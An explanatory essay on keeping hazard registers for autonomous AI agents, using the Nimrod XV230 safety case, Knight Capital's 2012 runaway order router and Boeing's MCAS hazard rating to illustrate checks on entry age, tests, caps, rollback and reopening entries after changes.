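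Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. Providers must maintain a documented risk management process for as long as the system is in use. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. Before release, they must test the system against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Article 9 doesn't prescribe a hazard log, but a well-kept log would supply much of what the article requires.

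These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that repairs its owner's code will usually fall outside both groups, so its register is voluntary.

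### The fire risk on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, after refuelling in mid-air, and then exploded. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which examined both the fire and the aircraft's history.

A duct carried hot air from the engines through a bay in the lower fuselage, close to the fuel tanks. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) puts the pipe temperature at 400 degrees. The manufacturers created the danger in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit that drew hot air through it in flight in about 1979, and installed permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

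Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, so the source of the fuel is uncertain. Haddon-Cave thought an overflow during refuelling was most likely. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the fuel probably left through a relief valve further forward, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into the bay. If so, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and the crew and mechanics did nothing wrong. An FMEA that went through the parts one at a time could have missed the danger because no part had to fail, but a log entry for "fire in the bay" would have covered it.

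### How the safety case was compiled and signed off

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, took part, and few people there knew the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

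According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and many had only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both "open" and "unclassified".

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives signed it off without reading any of them. The project team then had to assess the remaining risks itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable".

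Haddon-Cave held three BAE managers and three members of the project team primarily responsible for their organisations' failings, and criticised two people at QinetiQ. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

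Several entries also contained false information, as the Military Aviation Authority explains.

| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot-air duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some sections |
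| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

A mechanic could have corrected the first claim by looking into the bay, and any pilot would have known from memory that the second was wrong. The stated leak rate was far too low. If it applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. The safety case also omitted the route fuel could take from the relief valve to the bay, although people had already seen fuel leave the valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back.

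Everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But much of that record predated mid-air refuelling becoming a permanent feature, and the RAF flew the aircraft much harder from the late 1990s. A team can make the same mistake by citing an agent's six months without an incident when the agent got access to the payment system only last week.

The project team was also under pressure to save money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a target to cut the logistics organisation's output costs by 20% in five years. A 1998 report had warned about low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force, but the notes of a meeting about the report describe the warnings as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The project team's leader told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry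 removed a level of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepted these pressures as a partial explanation but not as an excuse.

### How a document can be finished when its entries are not

The Nimrod safety case that BAE delivered was complete in form, with hazard numbers, descriptions and recommendations, but some of its entries were unresolved. A signature on such a document covers the unresolved entries too, and later readers may take it as a reason not to check them. Once the project team had rated H73 "Tolerable", the entry no longer looked unfinished, although nobody had shown that any control worked.

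Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work Haddon-Cave recommends, describes a similar problem with the diagrams engineers use to present safety arguments. An engineer can easily write in a box that all identified hazards have acceptable controls and cite the hazard log as evidence. The box looks convincing even if the log contains little more than plans for further work.

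The same thing can happen with an agent's register. Suppose a company won't launch an agent until the launch checklist includes a link to its register. A language model can write 40 plausible entries in an afternoon, each with a spending cap, an alert and a rollback. Linking to those entries satisfies the checklist even if nobody has set the caps.

### What Haddon-Cave recommended in place of paperwork

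Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and listed a dozen faults he found in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long reports, partly to justify their invoices, and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Many people wrote safety cases only to comply with the rules, and in some consultancies secretaries prepared them. Auditors checked that staff had followed the process but seldom asked whether the safety case was any good.

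These faults also occurred outside the military. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard similar evidence, including a former railway inspector's complaint that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

Such records could be useless, or even harmful if they make people feel safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins discuss objections of this kind, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that safety cases may do harm even if one ignores their cost. They reject some criticisms as resting on false premises but take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

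Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them in a different form. He wanted one concise "risk case" for each type of aircraft, backed by a single risk register. The ministry's own staff would write it, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. It would be easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. He meant the new name to keep attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also agreed with Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that the case should argue that the risks are controlled, and list where they aren't yet, rather than argue that the system is safe.

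He argues for keeping these records because, properly used, they give people a structure for analysing, anticipating and reducing risks. In the review he also judged that a competent safety case would have identified the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the accident. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites this judgement to support the view that safety cases are crucial if used effectively. A single accident can't show how often safety cases prevent accidents. But his judgement is well supported here, because the hazard was already listed and numbered, and people only had to inspect the bay and act on the result.

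The ministry adopted only some of Haddon-Cave's advice. DE&S, its procurement and support organisation, credits his review with leading to the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. But the regulator still uses the term "safety case" and defines it as an argument that an aircraft is safe, in much the same words he wanted to replace. It also concedes in its manual that safety cases are all too often just places to store evidence, with no argument connecting it, so the new rules and regulator evidently didn't fix this.

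### Four checks on a register's upkeep

The Nimrod's faults suggest four checks that a team can run on any register.

A useful first measure is the age of the open entries, in days, for each severity class separately. The age of the oldest severe entry is more informative than the average, which can fall without anyone fixing anything. If one entry has been open for 400 days and someone adds nine that are 10 days old, the average drops from 400 to 49. Attaching a consequence to age also helps. For example, if a severe hazard stays open for more than 30 days, the agent could lose the permission that creates it until someone closes the entry.

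The share of entries with a passed test is probably the most useful of the four measures. Suppose a register has 40 entries and its owners have closed 34 (85%), but only 12 (30%) have passed a test on the current model and harness. The other 22 closed entries depend on someone's judgement, as H73 did when the project team rated it "Tolerable". Some of them may be reasonable decisions to accept a small risk, but the team should count those separately and record a name and a reason for each.

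A test should follow the two checks in ISO 14971. To test a 20-dollar spending cap, an engineer first confirms that the cap is set in the harness that is running, a check the Nimrod's fire suppression system would have failed. The engineer then starts a job that should exceed the cap and sees whether the job stops.

The named owner of each entry must also still work there. BAE, the project team and QinetiQ all had a role in the Nimrod safety case, but H73 still went unresolved. A reviewer can check whether someone owns an entry in more than name by asking what would make them reopen it. The check fails if they did not know the entry was theirs.

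The date of the last review is the easiest of the four to fake, since anyone can change it. The entry should also record what the reviewer compared with the running system. The reviewer also needs to check the review date against the date of the latest change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions. An entry reviewed on Monday is out of date if the agent got a new tool on Tuesday. The Nimrod's entry for the duct described it as used only to start the engines, but crews no longer flew the aircraft that way.

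Managers can undermine all of these measures by rewarding a low number of open entries, because the quickest way to close an entry is to change its status without addressing the risk. The administrator can refuse to close an entry until someone other than its owner supplies a test result or signs an acceptance of the risk.

The checks also apply only to hazards already in the register. They would have flagged H73, but not the route from the relief valve, which had no entry. To find such a gap, someone has to compare the register with reports from the system's users, who on the Nimrod had already seen where the fuel went.

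## Knight Capital: a trading program with no effective limit and a rollback that made losses worse

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, began trading shares nobody had ordered. Staff needed to stop it within minutes but took 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The program, an order router named SMARS, contained no AI, but like an agent in an autonomous loop, it acted without a person approving each step. It made well over a thousand trades a second that morning.

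The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock trading, reconstructed the events in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### How retired code started trading again

SMARS received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system, split each into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. One of its features, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counting function to an earlier point in the program so another application could use it. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop sending child orders when a parent order was complete, but nobody retested it.

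In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Engineers meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would start the new feature instead. They installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

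When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS.

SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 19,000 trades per order. (The 4 million are orders in the SEC's press release (2013) but trades in the settlement.) Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74, and would have to buy them back.

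This accident had at least four causes: retired code, a missing counter, a reused flag and a missed server. The failure mode was that SMARS kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete. A register entry for that failure mode would have applied whatever caused it.

### A signal that was not an alert

Knight's own systems detected the fault 89 minutes before the market opened. At 8:01, SMARS processed some other orders for the new programme, which were meant for pre-market trading. An internal system began to email a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled", and sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterward to find the problem.

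Knight therefore had a detection signal but no alert. The signal came early and identified both the router and the faulty feature, but nobody was assigned to respond to it. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so staff may have read "Power Peg disabled" as something they already knew. A usable alert would have gone to the engineer on duty and included an instruction, such as "SMARS is receiving orders for a retired feature. Disconnect it until you know why."

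A second signal came at the opening, when senior staff noticed a large volume of shares building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring tool, PMON, didn't display limits or send automatic alerts, so whoever was watching had to remember the figure. PMON also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected shares from several sources, staff couldn't quickly find out which program was responsible.

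Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes trying to stop the problem after noticing it. Staff kept SMARS connected to the market while they looked for the cause. According to the SEC, Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An alert field can provide this guidance by permitting the recipient to stop the system before anyone has explained the fault.

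### The rollback that spread the fault

During the search, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse because flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

The software engineer John Allspaw points out in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) that going back to the last working version is an ordinary response to trouble after an update. At Knight, however, the old version had been safe only because no orders carried the flag. The technicians restored it while flagged orders kept arriving, so the other servers began running the same combination that was already causing losses on the eighth.

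If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the rollback exposed up to eight times as many to the fault. The SEC's findings don't include the time of the rollback or the share of the loss that followed it, so nobody can use them to calculate how much the rollback cost.

An agent can fail in the same way. Suppose a team updates an agent and also changes the format of the tasks in its queue. If the new agent misbehaves and the team restores the old one without clearing the queue, the old agent may misread every task. The rollback field therefore needs to list everything that must be reverted together, including settings and queued tasks. The rollback should start by stopping the flow of work, and the team should test it with current inputs instead of the ones the old version used to receive.

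Rollback couldn't reverse the completed trades in any case. Unlike a deleted file, which may be restored from a backup, a trade has another party, who can usually hold Knight to it. Exchanges could cancel a trade only if its price was far enough from a reference price. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* gives the thresholds as 10% for stocks priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for those above $50. The NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six, according to The Trade. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, refused to go beyond the existing rules because she saw no good reason to spread the cost of Knight's mistake across the market. As a compensating action, Knight had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back the ones it had sold, at a loss.

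### The arithmetic of blast radius

The rough estimate of blast radius, a rate of harm multiplied by the time until the stop, becomes more useful if it separates detecting from stopping and includes any cap:

damage ≈ rate of harm × (time to detect + time to stop), up to any enforced cap

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012), published the next day, opened with the same per-minute figure. If Knight lost money at a steady rate, stopping SMARS after two minutes would have limited the loss to about $20 million.

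The same method can estimate the effect of a hard cap. Knight's unwanted long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion, or about $148 million for each minute of trading, and Knight lost about 7% of that value. The table uses a hypothetical cap of $100 million and assumes that the positions grew at a steady rate and that the loss was always 7%.

| When SMARS stops | Time after the opening | Unwanted positions | Approximate loss |
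|---|---|---|---|
| As happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| A person stops it | 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $100 million |
| A person stops it | 2 minutes | $300 million | $20 million |
| Software enforces a $100 million cap | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| Software enforces the account's $2 million limit | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |

A cap makes the loss depend mainly on a number the firm chose in advance, rather than on how quickly people understand an unfamiliar problem. Nobody can read a screen and disconnect a router in 0.8 seconds, so a limit that low is useful only if software enforces it. Knight had set a limit but had no software to enforce it. If all the unwanted shares went into that account, its position reached more than 3,000 times the limit. Elsewhere in the firm, Knight did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading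 group if those strategies lost too much money.

A cap also has to measure the right quantity. Knight had a price cap that blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the best market price, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 orders did. Position limits for some trading groups didn't count outstanding orders. Such a limit stops a program late, because outstanding orders can still become trades. At the average rate on 1 August, a cap that relied on figures 10 seconds old would have been exceeded by about $25 million.

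The tightest limit in this case would have been the number of shares in the parent order, which requires no dollar amount. SMARS could have compared the shares it was sending out with that number and refused to send more. The SEC gives this kind of comparison as an example of a control that Knight lacked. Similarly, an agent that handles refunds could refuse a second refund on the same purchase, which would catch an error that a daily spending cap might miss.

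Stopping a system also has drawbacks. In July 2015, the NYSE halted trading for about three hours after finding a fault in its systems. Allspaw (2019) recalls that he and three colleagues wrote to *The New York Times* to praise the decision, but that the newspaper instead ran an opinion piece calling the exchange "bumbling and irrelevant". A team that sets a low cap should expect some unnecessary stops and decide beforehand how many it will accept.

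### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that harm accrues evenly, but Knight was mostly accumulating positions during the 45 minutes, not losing $10 million each minute. As Popper explains, its trades pushed up the prices of many stocks, and the losses appear to have come when it had to sell the overvalued shares for less. INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group* describes a fire sale to reduce the firm's risk.

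A small position is easier to sell without moving the price, so the first two minutes probably cost less than $20 million. If the loss on each share rose in proportion to the number of shares Knight held, the total loss would rise with the square of the time, and stopping after two minutes would have cost less than $1 million. This is only an illustration, but it shows how wrong an estimate based on an average rate can be. Such an estimate can also be too low, which is more dangerous. For example, a rate measured before the rollback would have underestimated the harm that followed.

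A damage calculation that ends when the program stops leaves out the later effects. Knight's shares fell by 32% on the day and another 63% the day after. In a notice to shareholders, Knight Capital Group (2012) described a loss of confidence among customers and trading partners and a liquidity crisis that threatened its survival. It raised $400 million by issuing stock convertible into about 267 million shares, or roughly $1.50 a share. The shares had closed at $2.58 four days before the deal. Knight merged with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

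The harm also spread beyond Knight. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. Circuit breakers limited the impact, according to Schapiro's statement in CMS's *SEC* (2012). They automatically halt trading in a single stock after a sharp price change, and they didn't depend on Knight.

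A blast radius field should therefore use the worst plausible rate instead of the average, and separately list any harm that would continue after the agent is stopped. For example, if an agent writes wrong prices into a database, other programs may keep using them long after someone shuts the agent down.

### What the market access rule already required

The SEC adopted the market access rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010. Knight had to comply with most of it from July 2011 and the rest from November 2011. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a pre-set capital threshold and erroneous orders, including apparent duplicates. Brokers must also keep a written description of their controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

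Knight had neither an automatic firm-wide threshold nor an adequate check on the orders leaving SMARS. It had assessed its controls before the rule took effect, but mostly by listing existing controls and confirming that they worked, and nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, essentially described an FMEA when he said in the SEC press release that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

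Knight's written description of its controls was also still incomplete a year after the deadline. The chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls complied, and he didn't notice the error. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, now describes regular testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate.

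Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade and added a check of the test data to a checklist. In FRACAS terms, it corrected the cause it had found but left the failure mode in place, because it didn't ask more broadly what would stop erroneous orders from any of its systems.

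The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost in the accident.

### The entry that the findings imply

The entry below is a reconstruction based on the SEC's findings, not a Knight document. The identifier, the owner, and the details of the alert and tests are invented.

| Field | Reconstructed entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | SMARS-01 |
| Failure mode | SMARS keeps sending child orders after the parent order is complete |
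| Cause | Suspected before the accident: a missing or wrong share count. Added afterward: a reused flag starts retired code on a server that missed an update |
| Effect | Knight holds positions nobody ordered and loses money reversing them; other investors trade at distorted prices |
| Severity | Highest: the losses could threaten the firm's survival within an hour |
| Detection signal | Shares sent out exceed shares ordered, for any parent order; any error message that names a retired feature |
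| Alert and recipient | Page to the SMARS engineer on duty and the head of risk, naming the server, with authority to disconnect SMARS at once |
| Blast radius | Without an enforced cap, all of the firm's capital; with one, the cap plus any orders it doesn't count |
| Containment | SMARS refuses child orders beyond the parent order's quantity; a separate program rejects orders over the firm-wide capital threshold, counting outstanding orders |
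| Rollback | Disconnect SMARS, cancel outstanding orders, stop incoming flagged orders, then restore one version on all eight servers. Completed trades: ask the exchange to cancel those that qualify and sell or buy back the rest |
| Tests | In a simulated market, leave old code on one server and send flagged orders. Expected: SMARS refuses the first excess order and one page goes out. Repeat with the share count switched off, to test the separate threshold, and again after a rollback |
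| Owner | The head of order routing, by name |
| Date last checked | 31 July 2012, with the software version on each of the eight servers |

The two limits in the containment field have to be in separate programs. Power Peg originally had its own limit, the share count, but lost it when engineers changed the surrounding code. That change would not have affected a threshold outside SMARS.

### How much of the entry is hindsight

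A good register entry is easy to write after the accident has happened. In studies, mock jurors who know the outcome consider it more likely, and the defendant more to blame, than those who don't. NYU's *Fighting Hindsight Bias in White-Collar Investigations* adds that the effect is stronger for worse outcomes. According to *Hindsight Bias* (2012), many countries' laws therefore judge people only on what they could reasonably have known at the time.

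Allspaw applies this criticism to the SEC's findings. He argues that they describe broken rules but can't explain the accident, because a list of what people failed to do doesn't show why their actions made sense to them. He asks whether Knight's precautions would seem more prudent if it had lost only $1,000, and whether the SEC's paragraph about the 97 emails would read differently if there had been just one. He also asks whether the system had sent such emails before and what convinced the technician that all eight servers had the new code. The SEC answers neither of these last two questions. He objects that terms such as "reasonably designed" get their meaning from the outcome, and that Knight's controls therefore looked adequate until they failed.

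A commenter on Kitchen Soap's post disagreed, because the SEC had required risk controls at exactly this point years earlier. Allspaw replied that the rule lets firms decide what threshold is "appropriate". He is right that the rule doesn't set a number, but Knight had no automatic firm-wide threshold of any size. Knight's engineers had also foreseen the danger by 2003 at the latest, since Power Peg's original share count was there to stop the router from trading more than the customer had ordered.

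It therefore seems fair to expect the failure mode and the containment in the reconstructed entry, because someone could have written both on 31 July 2012. It is much harder to argue that Knight should have listed the reused flag and the missed server. Nor could anyone have known that the emails about Power Peg mattered more than the other messages staff received the next morning. Dating each part of an entry, as in the cause field here, shows later readers which parts were written before the failure.

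Hindsight can also lead a team to choose too narrow a fix. *Choosing remedies after accidents*, by Morris, Moore and Sim, reports experiments in which many participants who came up with an "if only" thought about an accident went on to choose remedies aimed at human error, even when such remedies didn't otherwise appeal to them. At Knight, the obvious thought is "if only the technician had copied the code to the eighth server", which suggests having a second technician check the work. The SEC suggests such a check, and it would have been cheap. But it would not have helped with the test data in October 2011, whereas a firm-wide limit on orders could have reduced the loss in both cases.

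## Boeing's MCAS: the assumptions behind a hazard rating

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a faulty sensor set off an automatic function called MCAS, and all 346 people on board died. Boeing had already assessed the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake and rated it "major", the second mildest of four severity classes. That rating depended on its engineers' assumption that pilots would deal with such a fault within seconds.

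### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found in tests that these engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

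*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published by US accident investigators at the NTSB in September 2019, describes how MCAS operated. MCAS worked only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, it moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which are normally used to set the stabiliser so that nobody has to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. But if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS acted again five seconds after the pilots' correction.

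Boeing limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation, a limit engineers call its authority. A pilot's correction reset MCAS, which could then move the stabiliser by the full amount again, so the limit didn't apply to the total movement. An agent's 20-dollar spending cap has the same weakness if it applies to each run and the harness can restart the run any number of times.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Two flight control computers alternated from flight to flight, and each read the sensor on its own side.

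### Three flights with a faulty sensor

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off from Denpasar with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook throughout the 96-minute flight, which is a stall warning, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. This took the crew 3 minutes and 40 seconds, during which MCAS activated 12 times. When the captain reconnected the motor, the movement started again almost at once, so he disconnected it and the crew trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta.

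After landing, he told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings but didn't mention the shaking column or the cutout switches. The next morning, a different crew took off as flight 610 in the same aircraft, which still had the same fault. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each activation, though only partly for the last few, and never used the cutout switches. All 189 people on board died.

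The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, then ordered an expanded flight manual procedure. If this happened, pilots were to use the cutout switches and leave the motor disconnected for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. MCAS activated twice before the crew disconnected the trim motor with the cutout switches. By then the stabiliser was holding the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests someone had reconnected the motor. MCAS activated again five seconds later. All 157 people on board died.

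### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In late 2012, Boeing did a functional hazard assessment of MCAS, which rates the harm if a function fails or acts when it shouldn't. Pilots tried two MCAS hazards in a full-motion simulator. In one, MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake up to its full authority, then 0.6 degrees. In the other, the stabiliser ran for three seconds. Boeing rated both "major" in normal flight. That class covers events of remote probability that could reduce control or redundancy, or add to the crew's workload.

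The NTSB lists four of the assumptions behind this rating. The three flights contradicted all of them to some degree.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| An uncommanded movement is "readily recognizable", and pilots can counter it with normal control movements and no specific procedure | Both Lion Air crews pulled back on the column within about three seconds, but one took 3 minutes 40 seconds to identify the problem and the other never did |
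| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | On flight 610, the force on the column reached 103 pounds; the regulatory limit is 75 |
| Pilots take "immediate action" to relieve the force, for example by retrimming | On flight 610, the captain began to trim 8 seconds into the second activation, and the crew's last corrections were too small |
| Pilots follow the procedures they have memorised | The crew of flight 610 never began the relevant procedure; the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches but apparently reconnected the motor |

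Boeing used these assumptions for all its aircraft, and they matched the FAA's guidance, which also let the company assume a response within three seconds. An engineer working on MCAS therefore had little reason to question them.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. They judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would trim out each movement. That holds if pilots fully correct each movement, because every activation then starts from the same position. But if each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees, which was the limit by the time of the accidents, and the pilots reverse only 2, the remaining half-degrees add up, and the fifth activation reaches the stabiliser's physical stop at 4.2 degrees. KNKT concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately assessed this case.

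The simulator tests also left out the faulty sensor reading and the warnings it would have set off. Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser directly, at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop, but they had no shaking column and no airspeed or altitude warnings to deal with. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions didn't adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once.

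A team can easily make the same mistake with fault injection. Suppose it tests a spending alert by setting the spending counter to 21 dollars by hand, and an engineer stops the agent within a minute. In a real incident, the agent might overspend because a network fault makes it retry everything, and the same fault might set off 40 other alerts. To test how the engineer would respond in those conditions, the team has to inject the network fault.

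Who takes the test also matters. KNKT notes that test pilots usually have exceptional skill and know more about the aircraft's design than airline pilots, although they train to imitate an average crew. Similarly, the engineer who wrote the alert is a poor choice for the drill, especially if they know the drill is coming.

### What the rating allowed

Because the rating was only "major", Boeing didn't have to do an FMEA of the failure or a fault tree analysis, which starts from a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The rating didn't require a second sensor either.

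Under the "major" rating Boeing chose, a failure may occur up to once in 100,000 hours. The next class, "hazardous", allows only one in 10 million. KNKT estimates from the Lion Air accident that the MAX's sensors failed about once in a million hours, which would meet the "major" limit but not the "hazardous" one. A single accident is weak evidence for a failure rate, however. In the wider 737 fleet, Boeing counted 25 false or genuine stall warnings around takeoff, most of them from sensor faults, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one in 10 million, roughly the "hazardous" limit. By either estimate, relying on a single sensor was acceptable if its failure was "major" but doubtful if it was "hazardous".

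The rating therefore determined how closely anyone had to look for evidence against it. A register has the same problem if it requires tests only for high-severity entries, because a team that underrates a failure then has no test to reveal the mistake. A remedy that takes little work is to require a test of any assumption that keeps an entry out of the highest severity classes.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

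In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. The system's authority rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at low speed, but only to 0.65 degrees at high speed. Boeing reassessed both hazards and kept both ratings.

According to KNKT, Boeing reasoned that high speed was the critical case and that the 2012 results still applied because the limit at high speed had barely changed. Boeing considered low speed less dangerous and rated an activation to the full 2.5 degrees there as only "minor", so the overall rating stayed the same.

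It isn't clear what Boeing simulated to support this. KNKT reports in one passage that Boeing evaluated the low-speed case in the simulator to full authority, but in another that Boeing simulated only 0.6 degrees and never 2.5. The NTSB mentions a new simulator evaluation by pilots but doesn't give the angle. A tests field that recorded the exact conditions of each run would have made this clear.

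The larger limit also made more depend on the pilots. At the normal rate, the stabiliser moves 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so MCAS would have reached its original limit of 0.6 degrees before a pilot who took three seconds to respond had acted. Moving 2.5 degrees takes more than nine seconds. In terms of the blast radius formula from the Knight case, the cap originally limited the movement, but after 2016 the size of the movement depended on how quickly the pilot responded. It would also take only two uncorrected activations, instead of seven, to reach the physical stop.

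When Boeing reopened the entry, it mainly checked whether a single, larger movement would change the rating. It didn't revisit its assumptions about repeated activations, other alerts or the single sensor. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine aviation authorities from outside the US, found that design assumptions "were not adequately reviewed, updated, or validated" as MCAS changed. Nobody had flagged MCAS for extra study of how pilots would interact with it, so nobody designed tests for that purpose.

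News of the change also didn't reach everyone who needed it. Boeing briefed the FAA's flight test staff and updated a description of the system, but it didn't update its safety assessment of the stabiliser. KNKT thinks the FAA's flight control specialists may therefore not have known about the change.

A change in a system's power should reopen every register entry that depends on it. Suppose an agent can pay refunds of up to $60 without approval, and its team raises the limit to $250. The entry for oversized refunds needs a review. So does the entry for duplicate refunds, because each one can now cost about four times as much, and the entry for customers who trick the agent, because they have more to gain. To find such entries, the team can add a field to the register that lists the permissions, limits, components and human responses each entry relies on, and search it before making a change.

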